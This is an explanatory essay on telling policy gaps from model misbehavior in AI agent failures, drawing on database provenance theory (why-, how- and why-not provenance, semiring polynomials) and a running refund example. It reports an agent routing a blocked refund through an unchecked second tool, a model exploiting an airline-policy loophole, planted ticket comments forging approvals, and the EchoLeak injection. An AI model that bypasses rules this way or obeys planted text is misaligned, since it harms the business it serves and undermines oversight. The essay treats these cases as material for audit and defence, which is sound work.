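# Telling Policy Gaps from Model Misbehavior in AI Agent Failures: What Provenance Records Can Show

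## What has to be told apart when an agent's action does harm?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools. It can send email, run code, change database records or pay out money, often with nobody approving the individual steps. When one of those actions does harm, an investigator has to work out why from whatever records the system kept. The cause may be a missing rule, a rule the agent got around, or an instruction it misread. These faults need different repairs, but an ordinary log can look the same for all of them. Database researchers have long studied a related problem, called provenance, which is how to identify the facts and rules that produced a given result. Their theory and the experience of engineers who record provenance from running programs are relevant to what an agent's records must contain before anyone can assign a cause.

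### How an agent acts and what it leaves behind

The model only produces text. A surrounding program, the harness, turns some of that text into actions. In agents that write and run software, according to *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the model proposes a command, a file edit or a request to another program, the harness executes it and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the turn ends. Each such request is a tool call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines the term broadly, as any request made through the model that causes an outside system to read, write, compute, transmit or act on information. This includes both looking up an order and refunding it.

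The harness also assembles the model's input from the user's request, the results of earlier tool calls, and the system prompt, a standing text in which the developer or deploying company sets out the agent's role.

An agent's policy is the set of rules that apply to it. Some rules appear only in the system prompt, so compliance depends on the model. Others are also enforced in code. *LedgerAgent* (2026) describes a simulated shop whose policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card. A customer who had paid by gift card asked for a $989.70 refund to a Mastercard, and the agent agreed. A software gate then blocked the refund and returned the reason to the model.

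An audit trail is a record that lets someone check afterwards what the agent did. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend that companies by default store every input and output of the model and of the components around it. Many audit trails record far less. A payment system, for example, normally records payments but not the conversation that led to them.

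### Order 17

A shop's support agent pays 400 to the customer of order 17, and the shop never wanted to make that payment. The payment log holds one line:

`order 17 | to customer | 400 | support-agent | completed`

The shop's policy caps cash refunds at 100 unless a supervisor approves more. The purpose, stated in the preamble, is that no large sum should leave the shop without a second person's consent. Three sequences of events are consistent with the log line.

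- (a) *Store credit.* The policy has no clause on store credit. The agent issued 400 in store credit, with no approval.
- (b) *The second tool.* The agent tried to refund 400 in cash. The refund tool rejected the call and returned the cap as the reason. The agent then paid the money through a second tool that made no check.
- (c) *The approval.* A supervisor wrote "refund order 17", meaning one item worth 40. The agent refunded the whole order.

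### A test for each failure

A missing rule, or policy gap, is a failure in which no rule in force covered the harmful action, although the organization's stated purposes called for one. The test is whether the agent would have complied if the rule had existed and nothing else had changed. For example, if the policy had also capped store credit, would the agent have kept to the cap? Without the condition about stated purposes, every regretted action would count as a policy gap, since anyone can draft a rule afterwards that would have forbidden it.

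Anthropic ran a test of this kind, described in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (the technical report that accompanies the model). The test used τ²-bench, Sierra's simulated customer-service benchmark, in which the airline policy forbids changes to basic economy flights. The model found that it could upgrade the cabin and then change the flight, because the policy allowed upgrades and allowed flight changes in every other cabin. It wrote in its reasoning that this "would be within policy!" When Anthropic reworded the policy to say that it was meant to prevent any way of getting a modification, the model stopped doing this.

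One could still call this misbehavior, since the purpose of the ban was not hard to guess and Anthropic itself describes a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions. But the model stopped once the text covered the case, which suggests it was not determined to get around its rules. Anthropic gives no figures for the reruns, so it is unclear how reliably the wording worked.

A rule is bypassed when it applies, reaches the agent and forbids the action, but the agent acts anyway. Here the test is whether the harm would have been absent if the agent had obeyed the rule. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, found a simple case in the same airline test, where the model Mistral-Large-3 concluded that a reservation was ineligible for cancellation and then cancelled it. That may have been incoherence more than defiance, and only a knowing bypass is model misbehavior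 in the full sense, a failure caused by the model's choice. The second-tool history is ambiguous in the same way. The rejection message shows that the cap reached the agent, but the agent could conceivably have taken it for a limit on that one tool.

With misunderstood intent, the agent acts on a reading of its instruction that the person who gave it did not mean. The test is whether the agent acts correctly when given a clearer instruction, such as "refund the 40 item in order 17, nothing else". Ji and colleagues applied this test to 69 routine tasks for coding agents, such as deleting a stale branch of a code repository. They wrote 32 versions of each instruction and kept the environment and the correct action fixed. When the instruction named its target in full, the agent did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of the runs in which it acted. With references as vague as "the old one",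 that figure fell to 8.6%, and the share of runs that hit a wrong target rose from 9.6% to 75.1%. Only the wording changed between versions, so the wording explains the drop, but several of the models were small, so the rates will become outdated. The rates are also averages over many tasks. To explain a single incident, an investigator would have to rerun that case more than once, because a model's output varies from run to run.

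More than one test can be positive for the same failure. For example, a rule that every approval must state an amount would also have prevented the overpayment in the approval history. Working out how much each cause contributed to a failure requires further tools. The definitions refer to the situation at the time: which rules were in force, which of them the agent had received, and what the instruction meant to the person who gave it.

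Existing schemes for labelling agent failures do not make quite these distinctions. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) assigned each failed run one of nine root causes. Of 39 failures by a retail agent, they attributed 33.3% to a request that lacked needed information, 20.5% to instructions or plans that the agent did not follow, and 15.4% to a misread goal. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) uses yes/no questions to separate such labels, such as whether one can name the specific missing item, like a date or an account number. None of the nine categories is for cases that the policy did not address, so a failure like the store-credit payment would have to go under another heading, most likely one that faults the agent.

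### Gaps in the rules and gaps in enforcement

The unchecked payment tool in the second-tool history is an enforcement gap. A rule covered the action, but no software enforced it on the path the agent took. From outside, this looks like a policy gap, because in both cases the harmful call went through.

Cao's comparison of two parts of τ²-bench shows that gaps in the policy text and missing checks in the tools can occur separately. The airline policy lists conditions for cancelling a flight but warns that "the API does not check" them, so the interface the agent uses will accept a cancellation that breaks the rules. The retail policy leaves open whether a customer can still cancel an order after modifying it, but this does no harm because a modification moves the order out of "pending" status, and the tools then reject every further change. Cao counted 32 policy checks in the retail tools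 and 18 in the airline tools. He found seven airline tasks, but no retail tasks, whose outcome depended on what he calls a loophole (silent, ambiguous or contradictory policy text). He concedes that two domains are too few to separate the effect of the checks from that of the airline's more complicated rules.

Complete mediation is an old security principle meant to prevent enforcement gaps by having software check every attempted access at the moment of use. Surapani and colleagues apply it to tool calls and separate authentication, which establishes who is calling, from authorization, which establishes whether that caller may take the requested action. The shop's second tool may well have authenticated the agent, but it had no step to check whether the agent was allowed to pay 400 on order 17.

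### Cases outside the three

Sometimes a rule exists but never reaches the agent. Suppose the cap were only in the refund tool's code, and the agent had happened to pick the other tool first. This would be a failure to deliver and enforce the rule, not a policy gap or disobedience, because the shop had a rule and the agent never received it.

A plain slip, such as typing 400 for 40 or paying the wrong one of two customers with similar names, involves no dispute about rules or meaning. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) uses a rubric that separates such errors from policy violations that result from persuasion. A violation is attributed to persuasion when the agent commits it after pressure from a customer and it gives the customer what they wanted. Cancelling the wrong reservation is classed as an unrelated error.

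An outsider may also plant text for the agent to find. In a support-desk task from *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a ticket contains a comment in which the customer claims that a staff member has already agreed to a full refund. An agent that believed such a comment on order 17 would pay 400 and think it was following the rules. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) groups forged approvals and forged policies as text that distorts the agent's view of what it may do, and notes that provenance can expose the forgery. Planted text can also leave the agent's own role in the harm unclear. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw through which hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal private data. They could not tell from public information whether the model had mistaken the instructions for a trusted request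 or had recognized them as malicious and complied.

Finally, the record may contain too little information for any verdict. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, treat "undecidable" as a separate outcome from "comply" and "violate". They argue that if a field required for a verdict on a rule is missing from every recorded step that could bear on that rule, nobody can reach a verdict from the record, however many events it holds. A verdict on the shop's cap requires the form of payment, the amount and the approval, but the line for order 17 contains only the amount.

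### A log and a provenance record

More log entries would help, up to a point. If a log showed a rejected refund at 10:02 and a payment through another tool at 10:03, readers could see that the agent used the second tool after the refund was rejected. Nian and colleagues give a similar case, in which an agent sends an email after a policy check has blocked its first version. If the log omits the blocked attempt, the final email appears to have raised no policy concern.

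Now suppose that the log shows the supervisor's message at 10:02 and the payment at 10:03. This sequence does not show whether the payment depended on the message, on a customer's claim in the ticket, or on the fact that the policy does not mention store credit. In general, according to Nian and colleagues, a trace records what each step did but not what it relied on, so investigators have to infer the dependencies. A provenance record holds those dependencies, linking the payment to the specific message, policy version and order total behind it. Such links are much harder to establish for a language model, which takes in all its text together, than for a database query.

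Surapani and colleagues usefully distinguish two graphs. One shows who passed authority to whom, and the other shows where each piece of content came from and where it can flow. The graphs differ when an approval is forged, because the customer's comment prompted the payment even though the customer never had the authority to approve it.

Published accounts of real incidents often give no more detail than the shop's log. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, classified 695 of them, including one in which a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs and it bought a dozen. Either a misread request or the lack of any rule on purchases would explain that.

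### What follows from the diagnosis

If a rule was missing, the shop has to write one and preferably build it into the tools as well. If the agent knowingly bypassed a rule, the developer has to retrain the model or the shop has to withdraw it, and the shop should close the unchecked tool in the meantime. If the agent misread an approval, the remedy is to change how people give instructions, for example with a form that has fields for item and amount, or a harness that makes it easy for the agent to ask. Ji and colleagues found that the model Codex-5.1-mini asked the user a question in 31.8% of runs under its maker's own harness and in 10.5% under another one. They suspect that an explicit tool for asking makes the difference.

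Who must act also depends on the cause. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) divides unintended harm into agent-side failures such as a misread goal, operator-side failures such as an overly broad mandate, and environment-side failures such as planted text. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns insurers against reports that stop at "the chatbot hallucinated", because a poisoned training set, a hostile prompt and a flawed system prompt need very different precautions.

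A wrong diagnosis wastes money and leaves the fault in place. If a shop blames the model for the store credit, it will replace the model, and the new one will work under a policy with the same gap. If it blames the second-tool payment on a missing rule, it will add a rule to the prompt of an agent that has already disregarded one. If it mistakes the misread approval for a bypass, it will discard a sound model, and supervisors will keep writing unclear approvals such as "refund order 18".

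Cao documents both the misplaced blame and the misplaced repair. GPT-5's success rate was 32.4 percentage points lower on the seven airline tasks with loopholes than on the other tasks, while the two other models' rates were each about five points lower. Choosing a model by overall score would therefore have penalized GPT-5 partly for defects in the policy, though with four runs per task the size of the penalty is uncertain. Sierra later revised 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven, but left the policy unchanged. Two tasks that depend on the same clause now have opposite correct answers, because the customer asks for the upgrade-then-change route in one and refuses it in the other. Cao calls this contradictory, which is a little strong, since both answers would be right if the policy included the sentence he proposes (never suggest the upgrade as a workaround unless the customer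 explicitly requests it). The policy still lacks that sentence, so the next task written around the clause will start the same dispute.

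## What do why-provenance and how-provenance record?

Before the shop's refund tool pays out, it checks the request against the policy. The check works like a database query. It applies rules to facts, such as whether the ticket is open, and returns either a permission or nothing. The same inputs always produce the same result. Database researchers have developed detailed methods for explaining query results, and these apply to the check almost unchanged.

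For cash refunds, the shop's policy comes down to two rules:

- r1 permits a refund if the ticket is open, the order belongs to the customer and the amount is within the cap of 100.
- r2 permits a refund if the ticket is open, the order belongs to the customer and a supervisor has approved it.

Each input to a decision gets a label, or token, so that the decision can be traced. Here t stands for the open ticket, o for the customer's ownership of the order, s for the amount being within the cap, and a for the supervisor's approval. The rules have the tokens r1 and r2. In database work, rules usually count as part of the query and carry no token, but Bourgaux, Ozaki and Peñaloza (2023) point out in *Semiring Provenance for Lightweight Description Logics* that one can give a rule a token by adding one labelled fact to its premises. A comparison with a cap would also normally act as a filter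 and leave no trace, but it has a token here because anyone investigating order 17 will want to know whether the amount was within the cap.

### Which inputs suffice

"Why is this tuple in the database?" is how Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2001), in *Data Provenance*, phrased the problem in a talk (a tuple is a row of a table). For the shop, the row is a permission to refund order 17. An answer has to name inputs that suffice to produce it, and such a set of inputs is a witness. Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009), in *Provenance in Databases*, a survey of the field, give the formal definition. For a query Q, a database D and a result d, the set of witnesses is

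Wit(Q, D, d) = { J ⊆ D : d ∈ Q(J) }.

In other words, J is a witness if one could delete everything outside J, run the query again and still get d.

Suppose the customer asks for 40 and a supervisor has approved it, so all six inputs are present. Seven of their 64 subsets are witnesses, because they contain t and o together with either r1 and s, or r2 and a. If the database also holds ten facts about other customers, which have no bearing on this refund, the number of witnesses rises to 7,168, so the full set is useless as an explanation.

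Why-provenance is a much smaller collection, which Cheney and colleagues also call the witness basis. It contains one witness for each way in which the inputs satisfy the query as written. For the refund of 40 it is

{ {r1, t, o, s}, {r2, t, o, a} }.

Cheney and colleagues proved that every witness contains a member of this basis. The basis is therefore enough to recover every witness if the query is monotone, meaning that extra facts can add results but never remove them.

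Why-provenance records separate sets of inputs, whereas lineage, an older notion, puts all the contributing inputs into one set, {r1, r2, t, o, s, a}. An investigator with only the lineage could easily conclude that the refund of 40 depended on the supervisor's approval. The why-provenance shows that it did not, because the cap alone was enough.

A system can compute why-provenance while it runs the query. When the query offers alternatives, the system pools their witnesses. When the query uses two inputs jointly, the system merges each witness for one input with each witness for the other. Merging {a} with {a} gives {a}, so the result does not show that the query used a twice.

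### From sets to polynomials

Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, introduced a fuller record that they called how-provenance. They had noticed that databases with uncertain rows, probabilities, duplicate rows and lineage all carried out the same pattern of calculation on their labels. A query combines labels in one way when it uses facts jointly and in another way when it has alternatives. Green and colleagues wrote multiplication for joint use and addition for alternatives. The permission for the refund of 40 then carries

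r1·t·o·s + r2·t·o·a.

This reads as "r1 with t, o and s, or r2 with t, o and a".

The notation is based on a commutative semiring, a set of values with addition and multiplication. Order and grouping do not affect the result of either operation, multiplication distributes over addition, and 0 and 1 behave as they do in arithmetic. It need not have subtraction or division. The value 0 marks a fact that is not in the database.

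Green and colleagues proved that the usual identities of database queries hold for labelled data exactly when the labels obey these laws, which make them a commutative semiring. For example, joining a table to the union of two others gives the same result as joining it to each one and then taking the union. The shop could therefore rewrite its policy as "open ticket, own order, and either the cap or an approval". The permission would carry t·o·(r1·s + r2·a), which multiplies out to the same expression as before.

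The list omits x + x = x and x·x = x because both identities fail in databases that count duplicate rows, which Green and colleagues wanted to cover. As a result, a fact that provides two alternative derivations can appear as 2a, and a fact that a rule uses twice appears as a².

The expressions are polynomials with whole-number coefficients, and they are the most general form of such a record. For any semiring and any assignment of its values to the tokens, evaluating the polynomial gives the same answer as running the query directly on those values. In an example from Green and colleagues, a result has the provenance 2r² + rs, which means the query derives it in three ways. Two of them use r twice, and the third uses r and s once each. If the table holds five copies of row r and one of row s, the polynomial comes to 2·25 + 5 = 55, which is the number of copies of the result that the query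 returns.

The polynomial does not record order, since a·t equals t·a. *Query By Provenance* (Deutch and Gilad, 2016) makes this point with travel routes, where two trips across the same borders in a different order look identical. In the shop's case, r2·t·o·a does not show whether the supervisor approved the refund before or after the customer opened the ticket. If the order matters, the facts themselves have to include the times.

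### What remains for 400

A refund of 400 exceeds the cap, so s becomes 0, which makes its whole term 0. If there is also no approval, a is 0 too, and the whole expression equals 0.

| Request on order 17 | Provenance of the permission | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| 40, with approval | r1·t·o·s + r2·t·o·a | permitted in two ways |
| 40, without approval | r1·t·o·s | permitted under the cap |
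| 400, with approval | r2·t·o·a | permitted by the approval |
| 400, without approval | 0 | refused |

The same operation answers counterfactual questions. Setting a to 0 in r2·t·o·a gives 0, so the check would have refused the refund of 400 without the approval. Setting r1 to 0 changes nothing, so the cap rule had no part in the decision. For the refund of 40, setting either s or a to 0 leaves one term, while setting both to 0 makes the whole polynomial 0. Quantifying how much responsibility each of two such alternatives bears requires a separate measure.

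These answers cover only the refund tool's check, not whether the 400 would have been paid. Without the approval, the tool would have rejected the refund, but the agent might then have paid it through the shop's unchecked second tool, which no polynomial from the refund tool can rule out.

To prevent a permission, someone has to work out which inputs to remove. Database researchers call this the view deletion problem. Removing a result requires removing at least one input from every minimal witness, meaning a witness that contains no smaller one. The approved refund of 40 disappears if the shop removes t, or o, or one token from each of the pairs {r1, s} and {r2, a}. These options have different side effects: closing the ticket blocks every refund on it, and repealing r2 blocks approved refunds for all customers.

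Cheney and colleagues report that finding the smallest deletion, or one without side effects, is NP-hard for queries that combine joint use with alternatives, as this policy does. A shop with two rules can try all the options by hand, so this difficulty matters mainly for large policies.

### Two approvals from one person

Suppose the shop requires two approvals for refunds above 1,000. An employee writes the rule as "there is an approval x for this order and an approval y for this order" but forgets to add that x and y must come from different people. A supervisor, Dana, approves a refund of 1,200. Her single approval matches both x and y, so the check permits the refund.

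Here, a stands for Dana's approval and b for an approval by a colleague, Lee. Leaving out the other factors, the possible rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Only Dana approves | Dana and Lee approve |
|---|---|---|
| One approval | a, why-provenance {{a}} | a + b, why-provenance {{a}, {b}} |
| Two approvals, same person allowed | a², why-provenance {{a}} | a² + 2ab + b², why-provenance {{a}, {b}, {a, b}} |
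| Two approvals from different people | 0, no witness | 2ab, why-provenance {{a, b}} |

(The coefficient in 2ab arises because Dana can fill the role of x and Lee that of y, or the reverse.)

When only Dana approves, the defective rule and a plain one-approval rule have the same why-provenance. Their polynomials differ, and the exponent in a² reveals the fault because it shows that one approval met both of the defective rule's approval requirements.

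An investigator who knows that the shop wanted two approvals would already be suspicious of {{a}}. But {{a}} fits two mistakes. The tool may have been running an old one-approval rule, in which case the shop has to install the right version. Or it may have been running the new rule, in which case the shop has to rewrite that rule. Testing the tool can't show which rule it was running, because both permit exactly the same refunds in every possible database, including refunds with only one approval.

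Reading the rule would also answer the question, if the record identifies the version in force. But with the polynomial, a program can search thousands of decisions for squared approval tokens, even if no one suspects a particular rule.

How-provenance depends on how a query is worded. Cheney and colleagues give two equivalent queries for which the same result carries *t* in one case and *t*² + *t*·*t*′ in the other, whereas minimal witnesses are the same for all equivalent queries. This dependence is useful for someone debugging a policy, since the wording is what they have to fix. But database software often simplifies a query before running it, and a good optimizer would drop the second approval condition as redundant, which would reduce the provenance to *a*. To catch the error, the tool has to record how the rule as written applied to the facts.

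Most squared tokens are harmless. In an example from the survey, a travel agency's row appears as t1² because the query reads it twice, once for the agency's home city and once for its phone number. Deutch and Gilad likewise attribute most repeated use to how a query operates. A squared order token probably means that a rule read the order twice, but a squared approval token should be checked more closely.

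The search can also miss a fault. Suppose Dana clicks "approve" twice and the system stores two entries, a1 and a2. A rule that requires two different entries, but not two different people, then yields 2·a1·a2. This result contains no square and looks the same as a proper double approval until someone checks who made the entries.

The one-approver example is a slightly stronger argument for polynomials than the one Green and colleagues gave. They compared results with the provenance 2s² + rs and 2r² + rs, and objected that "why-provenance" gives {r, s} for both. They used the term for the single set that Cheney and colleagues call lineage. Sets of witnesses do distinguish these two results, since s alone suffices for one and r alone for the other. In the one-approver example, the sets of witnesses are also the same, so the exponent is needed to tell the results apart.

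### Counts, costs and clearance levels

A polynomial can be evaluated in any semiring, so one record can be used to answer questions that nobody had in mind when the tool made it. *Provenance Analysis for Logic and Games* (Grädel and Tannen, 2019) lists several semirings that researchers use this way. The table applies them to two of the shop's decisions, using invented token values.

| What one wants to know | Alternatives (+) | Joint use (·) | 40, with approval | 400, with approval |
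|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the refund permitted? | or | and | yes | yes |
| In how many ways? | add | multiply | 2 | 1 |
| How many minutes does the quickest justification take? | take the minimum | add | 2 | 32 |
| How much confidence does the best justification deserve? | take the maximum | multiply | 1 | 0.3 |
| What clearance does a reader need to see a full justification? | take the lower level | take the higher level | internal | confidential |

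The cost is measured in minutes. Looking up the ticket or the order takes one minute, getting an approval takes 30, and the other tokens take no time. A missing fact has infinite cost, which serves as 0 here, so the cap route is ruled out for the 400. For the confidence, every token has the value 1 except the approval, which has 0.3, perhaps because it came from a ticket comment that the customer could have written. In the clearance row, supervisors' messages are assumed to be confidential and everything else internal. An auditor with internal clearance could then verify why the tool permitted 40, but not why it permitted 400.

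The confidence figure is not the probability that the permission was justified, because that probability would have to account for both routes, which share the facts t and o. Cheney and colleagues give an example of a result that needs one row of probability 0.7 together with either of two others, of probability 0.6 and 0.5. The correct answer is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Calculating each route separately (0.42 and 0.35) and then combining them as if they were independent gives 0.623. Working from the expression for the whole result avoids this error because the expression shows which row the routes share.

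Green and colleagues developed the polynomials for ORCHESTRA, a project on sharing data between independent databases, where they wanted to evaluate them later to apply trust conditions and propagate deletions. The shop might also need to do this. If it learns in June that an intruder controlled Dana's account in May, it can set all her May approvals to 0 and list every permission whose polynomial becomes 0. A refund of 40 that she approved would not be on the list, because the cap allowed it even without her approval.

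A system can build the polynomial while the check runs, or reconstruct it afterwards from the facts, the rules and the result. Cheney and colleagues call the first approach eager and the second lazy. The eager approach takes extra time and storage. Gatterbauer's lecture slides, *Principles of scalable data management*, give an overhead of about 30% for ORCHESTRA. The lazy approach adds no work while the check runs but fails if the source data are no longer available.

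For an audit, altered data may be worse than missing data. By the time someone investigates order 17, the ticket will probably have closed, the cap may have changed, and a supervisor may have added an approval after the payment. A reconstruction from the live tables could then produce r2·t·o·a for a payment that had no approval when it went out. Unless the shop keeps dated copies of every fact and rule, the tool should record the polynomial at the time of the decision.

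### The check and the agent's choice

Even for policy checks, the theory works best for positive queries, which depend only on facts being present. A clause such as "unless the shop has already refunded this order" depends on a fact being absent. According to Grädel and Tannen, attempts to extend the framework to such clauses had led in different directions, and they propose a new semiring with separate tokens for a fact and its negation. Refusals are similarly difficult because their polynomial is 0 whether the ticket was closed, the order belonged to someone else or the approval was missing. Explaining why a result is absent requires other methods.

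Rules that refer to themselves can make how-provenance infinite. If supervisors may delegate their authority, and Dana delegates to Lee, who delegates back to Dana, then Dana's authority has infinitely many derivations. Green and colleagues use infinite series instead of polynomials here. Why-provenance stays finite, because a finite number of facts has only finitely many subsets.

Polynomials also do not show where a value came from. *Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) distinguishes the data that influenced a result's existence from where-provenance, the location from which a query copied the data. Cheney and colleagues proved that no semiring can express where-provenance in general. If the order total and the approved amount are both 400, the polynomial is the same whichever field the tool copied. A record that has to account for the figure itself needs a link from the payment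 to the field the tool copied.

On order 17, however, the agent supplied the figure, and the theory does not cover this case because all the methods above start from a query that someone can inspect. Buneman, Khanna and Tan noted in their talk that finding the provenance of a query's output requires analysing the query. They called this a "small but important part of the problem" and treated databases that people edit by hand as a separate issue. An agent's tool call is more like an edit by hand. The model takes in the ticket, the policy and the supervisor's message and proposes a refund of 400, but there is no written rule from which to derive a polynomial.

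One could still try to apply the definition of a witness by deleting parts of the model's input and rerunning the model to see whether it makes the same call. But the theorems would no longer hold, because the same input can lead to different calls on different runs. Deleting a message can also prompt a new action, for example if the message was a warning, so a larger input may fail to produce a call that a smaller one did.

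Of the three possible histories of order 17, only the misread approval gives the payment a polynomial. When the agent issued store credit, neither rule applied and no check took place. When it used the second tool, the rejected refund had the value 0, and the payment went through without a check. In the approval history, assuming the tool accepted "refund order 17" as an approval for any amount, the payment has the polynomial r2·t·o·a. This correctly explains why the tool let the payment through, but the supervisor meant 40, and the polynomial doesn't record why the agent asked for 400. To find out, an investigator would need a record of the model's input when it made the call.

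## How can a record show that a rule was missing?

No check took place in the store-credit history of order 17, so there is no permission whose provenance an investigator could trace. Anyone who suspects a missing rule has to explain the absence of a refusal, and the log has no entry for a refusal that never happened, so they have no record to start from.

### Explaining an absent result

Why-not provenance explains why a query did not return a given result. *PUG* (Lee, Ludäscher and Glavic, 2018) builds on an earlier observation that asking why a query did not return a result is the same as asking why the negated query did return it. A method that supports negation can therefore explain both present and missing results.

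Their example is a table of train connections and a rule for pairs of cities that a traveller can connect with exactly one change, but not directly:

`reach(X, Y) :- train(X, Z), train(Z, Y), not train(X, Y)`

The left side of a rule holds if every condition on the right, called a goal, holds. PUG, the software that Lee and colleagues built, explains step by step why someone can't get from Seattle to New York under such a rule.

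1. It sets X to Seattle and Y to New York and tries each of the four cities in the table as the place Z to change trains.
2. In each of the four attempts it marks the goals that failed. With Washington as Z, both train goals fail.
3. It links each failed goal to the fact responsible, here the missing rows for Seattle–Washington and Washington–New York.
4. It leaves out goals that succeeded. There is no direct train from Seattle to New York, but the rule requires that, so it did not contribute to the failure.

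A result is absent only if every attempt to derive it failed, so an explanation of its absence has to cover every attempt. It needs to include only one failed goal for each.

The search must be limited, so PUG tries only values from a stated range. If the table also had a column of ticket prices, a search over every value in the table would test "59 dollars" as a place to change trains. Lee and colleagues have the user specify which values make sense in each column.

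The refund tool's polynomial is 0 for every refusal, but the separate tokens that Grädel and Tannen use for negated facts can recover the reason. They rewrite a negated statement until "not" stands only in front of single facts. Leaving out the rule tokens, the shop's condition for a cash refund is t·o·(s + a): open ticket, own order, and either the cap or an approval. The negation of this has the value

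¬t + ¬o + ¬s·¬a,

where the token of any false statement becomes 0. An unapproved refund of 400 on an open ticket yields ¬s·¬a, so the tool refused it because it was over the cap and also had no approval. A refund of 40 on a closed ticket yields ¬t.

They also interpret such expressions as games. One player, the defender, defends the refusal and chooses one of the alternatives, and an opponent may challenge any part of that alternative. To defend the refusal of 400, the defender must be able to answer both "was it within the cap?" and "did anyone approve it?". The value of the refusal is the sum of the values of all the defender's strategies.

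In both methods, every absent fact appears in the explanation because some rule refers to it. The approval has a token because r2 requires an approval, but a rule that nobody wrote has no token or node in the graph.

### Why was the store credit not refused?

The shop's cap can also be written as a rule for refusals:

`refuse(P) :- cash(P), over100(P), not approved(P)`

For the store credit, the question is why refuse(17) does not follow. There is only one rule and one payment to try, so the graph is short:

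```
refuse(17)              absent
  cap rule with P = 17  failed
    goal cash(17)       failed
      fact cash(17)     absent
```

The amount was over 100 and nobody had approved it, so those two goals succeeded and can be set aside. The policy did not call for a refusal because its only relevant rule covers cash, and this was not cash.

The same question separates the three histories of order 17, provided that the record contains the form of payment, the amount and any approval.

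| History | Does the policy call for a refusal? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Store credit | no | the goal "cash" failed |
| The second tool | yes | all three goals held, but no software checked them on that path |
| The approval | no | the goal "not approved" failed, because an approval exists |

In the second-tool history the rule was there and covered the payment, so an investigator can rule out a policy gap.

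The graph shows where the policy's coverage ended, but not that the policy should have covered the store credit. If the shop had deliberately exempted store credit from the cap, perhaps because credit brings customers back, the graph would be identical. The policy would also allow a harmless store credit of 5 because it is not cash, although in that case a second goal would fail too.

The graph also doesn't provide a sensible repair. Lee and colleagues describe an older family of methods that explain a missing answer by finding facts to insert into the database. Here, such a method would lead to recording the payment as cash, which would trigger the cap but would be false. The shop has to change the rule instead.

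### Missing events in computer networks

Network engineers routinely deal with absences, because the first symptom they notice is usually that traffic has stopped. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2014), in *Diagnosing Missing Events in Distributed Systems with Negative Provenance*, read two months of posts on three mailing lists and found 94 about diagnosing a problem. In 67 of these (71%), the first symptom was that something expected had not happened. The shares on the individual lists were 52%, 74% and 83%. Threads about missing events also ended without a clear cause more often than the others.

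An investigation of an agent failure usually starts with something that happened, such as a payment that a shop notices. The investigator has to think to ask why the payment was not refused.

Wu and colleagues built a system called Y! (pronounced "Why not?") for networks in which a central program, the controller, installs forwarding entries in the switches. In one of their scenarios a web server stops receiving requests. While requests were arriving, ordinary provenance could explain each one, but once they stopped, there was nothing left to trace. Y! works backwards from the absence:

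- No requests reached the server because a switch on the way had no entry for forwarding them there.
- The controller would have installed that entry only if the switch had passed it a web request that matched no existing entry.
- The switch never did so, because a broader entry already matched web requests and sent them to a different port.
- The controller had installed the broader entry in response to an earlier request of another type, a name lookup.

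The explanation starts with a missing event and ends with one that happened, which ordinary provenance can trace further back. The cause was an overly broad rule, which is also a common fault in agent policies.

Negative provenance considers every chain of events that could have produced a missing event, whereas ordinary provenance follows only the chain that occurred. The full graph is often infinite, so Y! builds only the part needed to answer a given question. Wu and colleagues tested it on nine questions, seven of them about missing events. Pruning irrelevant branches and grouping long chains reduced the explanations from between 55 and 386 nodes to between 4 and 24, and no answer took longer than 0.33 seconds. The faults were known in advance, the simulated networks were small, and the researchers judged the explanations themselves. The tests therefore show that the method finds such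 faults, but they are weaker evidence of how much it would help an operator facing an unfamiliar one.

If several conditions for an event were missing, Y! reports only one sufficient reason, preferably the simplest, while PUG gives a full list of failed goals. One reason is enough for an operator who wants a quick diagnosis. The full list is safer for an audit, because an auditor who learned only one of two reasons why the cap did not stop a payment might close one gap and leave the other open.

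Y! also marks explanations as potentially incomplete when they depend on a period whose entries it deleted to save space. Any audit log should do the same, because otherwise an approval that the shop deleted from its records looks the same as one that nobody gave.

Wu and colleagues concede that Y! has no information about what a program was supposed to do. It can show in detail how a faulty program prevented an event, but only the operator can determine that the program was faulty.

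### Treating rules as data

Y! treats the controller's program as fixed. *Automated Bug Removal for Software-Defined Networks* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2017) drops this assumption. Its meta provenance stores the program itself as data, with an entry for each condition, constant and operator. An explanation can then show that a rule contains a 2 where a 3 would have produced the missing event.

In the paper's main example, an operator adds a second web server, copies an existing rule for it, and forgets to change the switch number from 2 to 3, so no traffic reaches the new server. The system finds that the copied rule would have created the missing entry if one condition had been different, and it proposes changes to that condition. Since infinitely many changes to a program are possible, the system ranks them and tries the highest-ranked first. Changing a constant ranks above writing a whole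 new rule because programmers often get constants wrong. The system then replays recorded traffic through each repaired program and rejects repairs that significantly alter where traffic goes.

Wu and colleagues tried this on five faults taken from published papers. The system generated 54 candidate repairs, of which 48 fixed the reported problem. Replaying past traffic then eliminated 34 of the 48 because of side effects, leaving two or three per fault. This is a good reason not to accept a new rule merely because it would have prevented the incident.

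The method carries over to the shop's cap. Someone asks why the policy did not refuse payment 17, and the search proposes changes that would have made it do so:

| Change to the policy | Effect on other payments |
|---|---|
| Replace "cash" with "store credit" in the cap rule | removes the cap on cash |
| Delete the condition "cash" | also requires approval for returning large deposits |
| Add a rule that caps store credit at 100 without approval | affects other large store credits |
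| Add a rule that refuses store credit on order 17 | none |

The shop could test each change on its records of past payments. Those records have to include refused attempts, because the change in the first row would do harm by letting through cash refunds that the tool used to reject.

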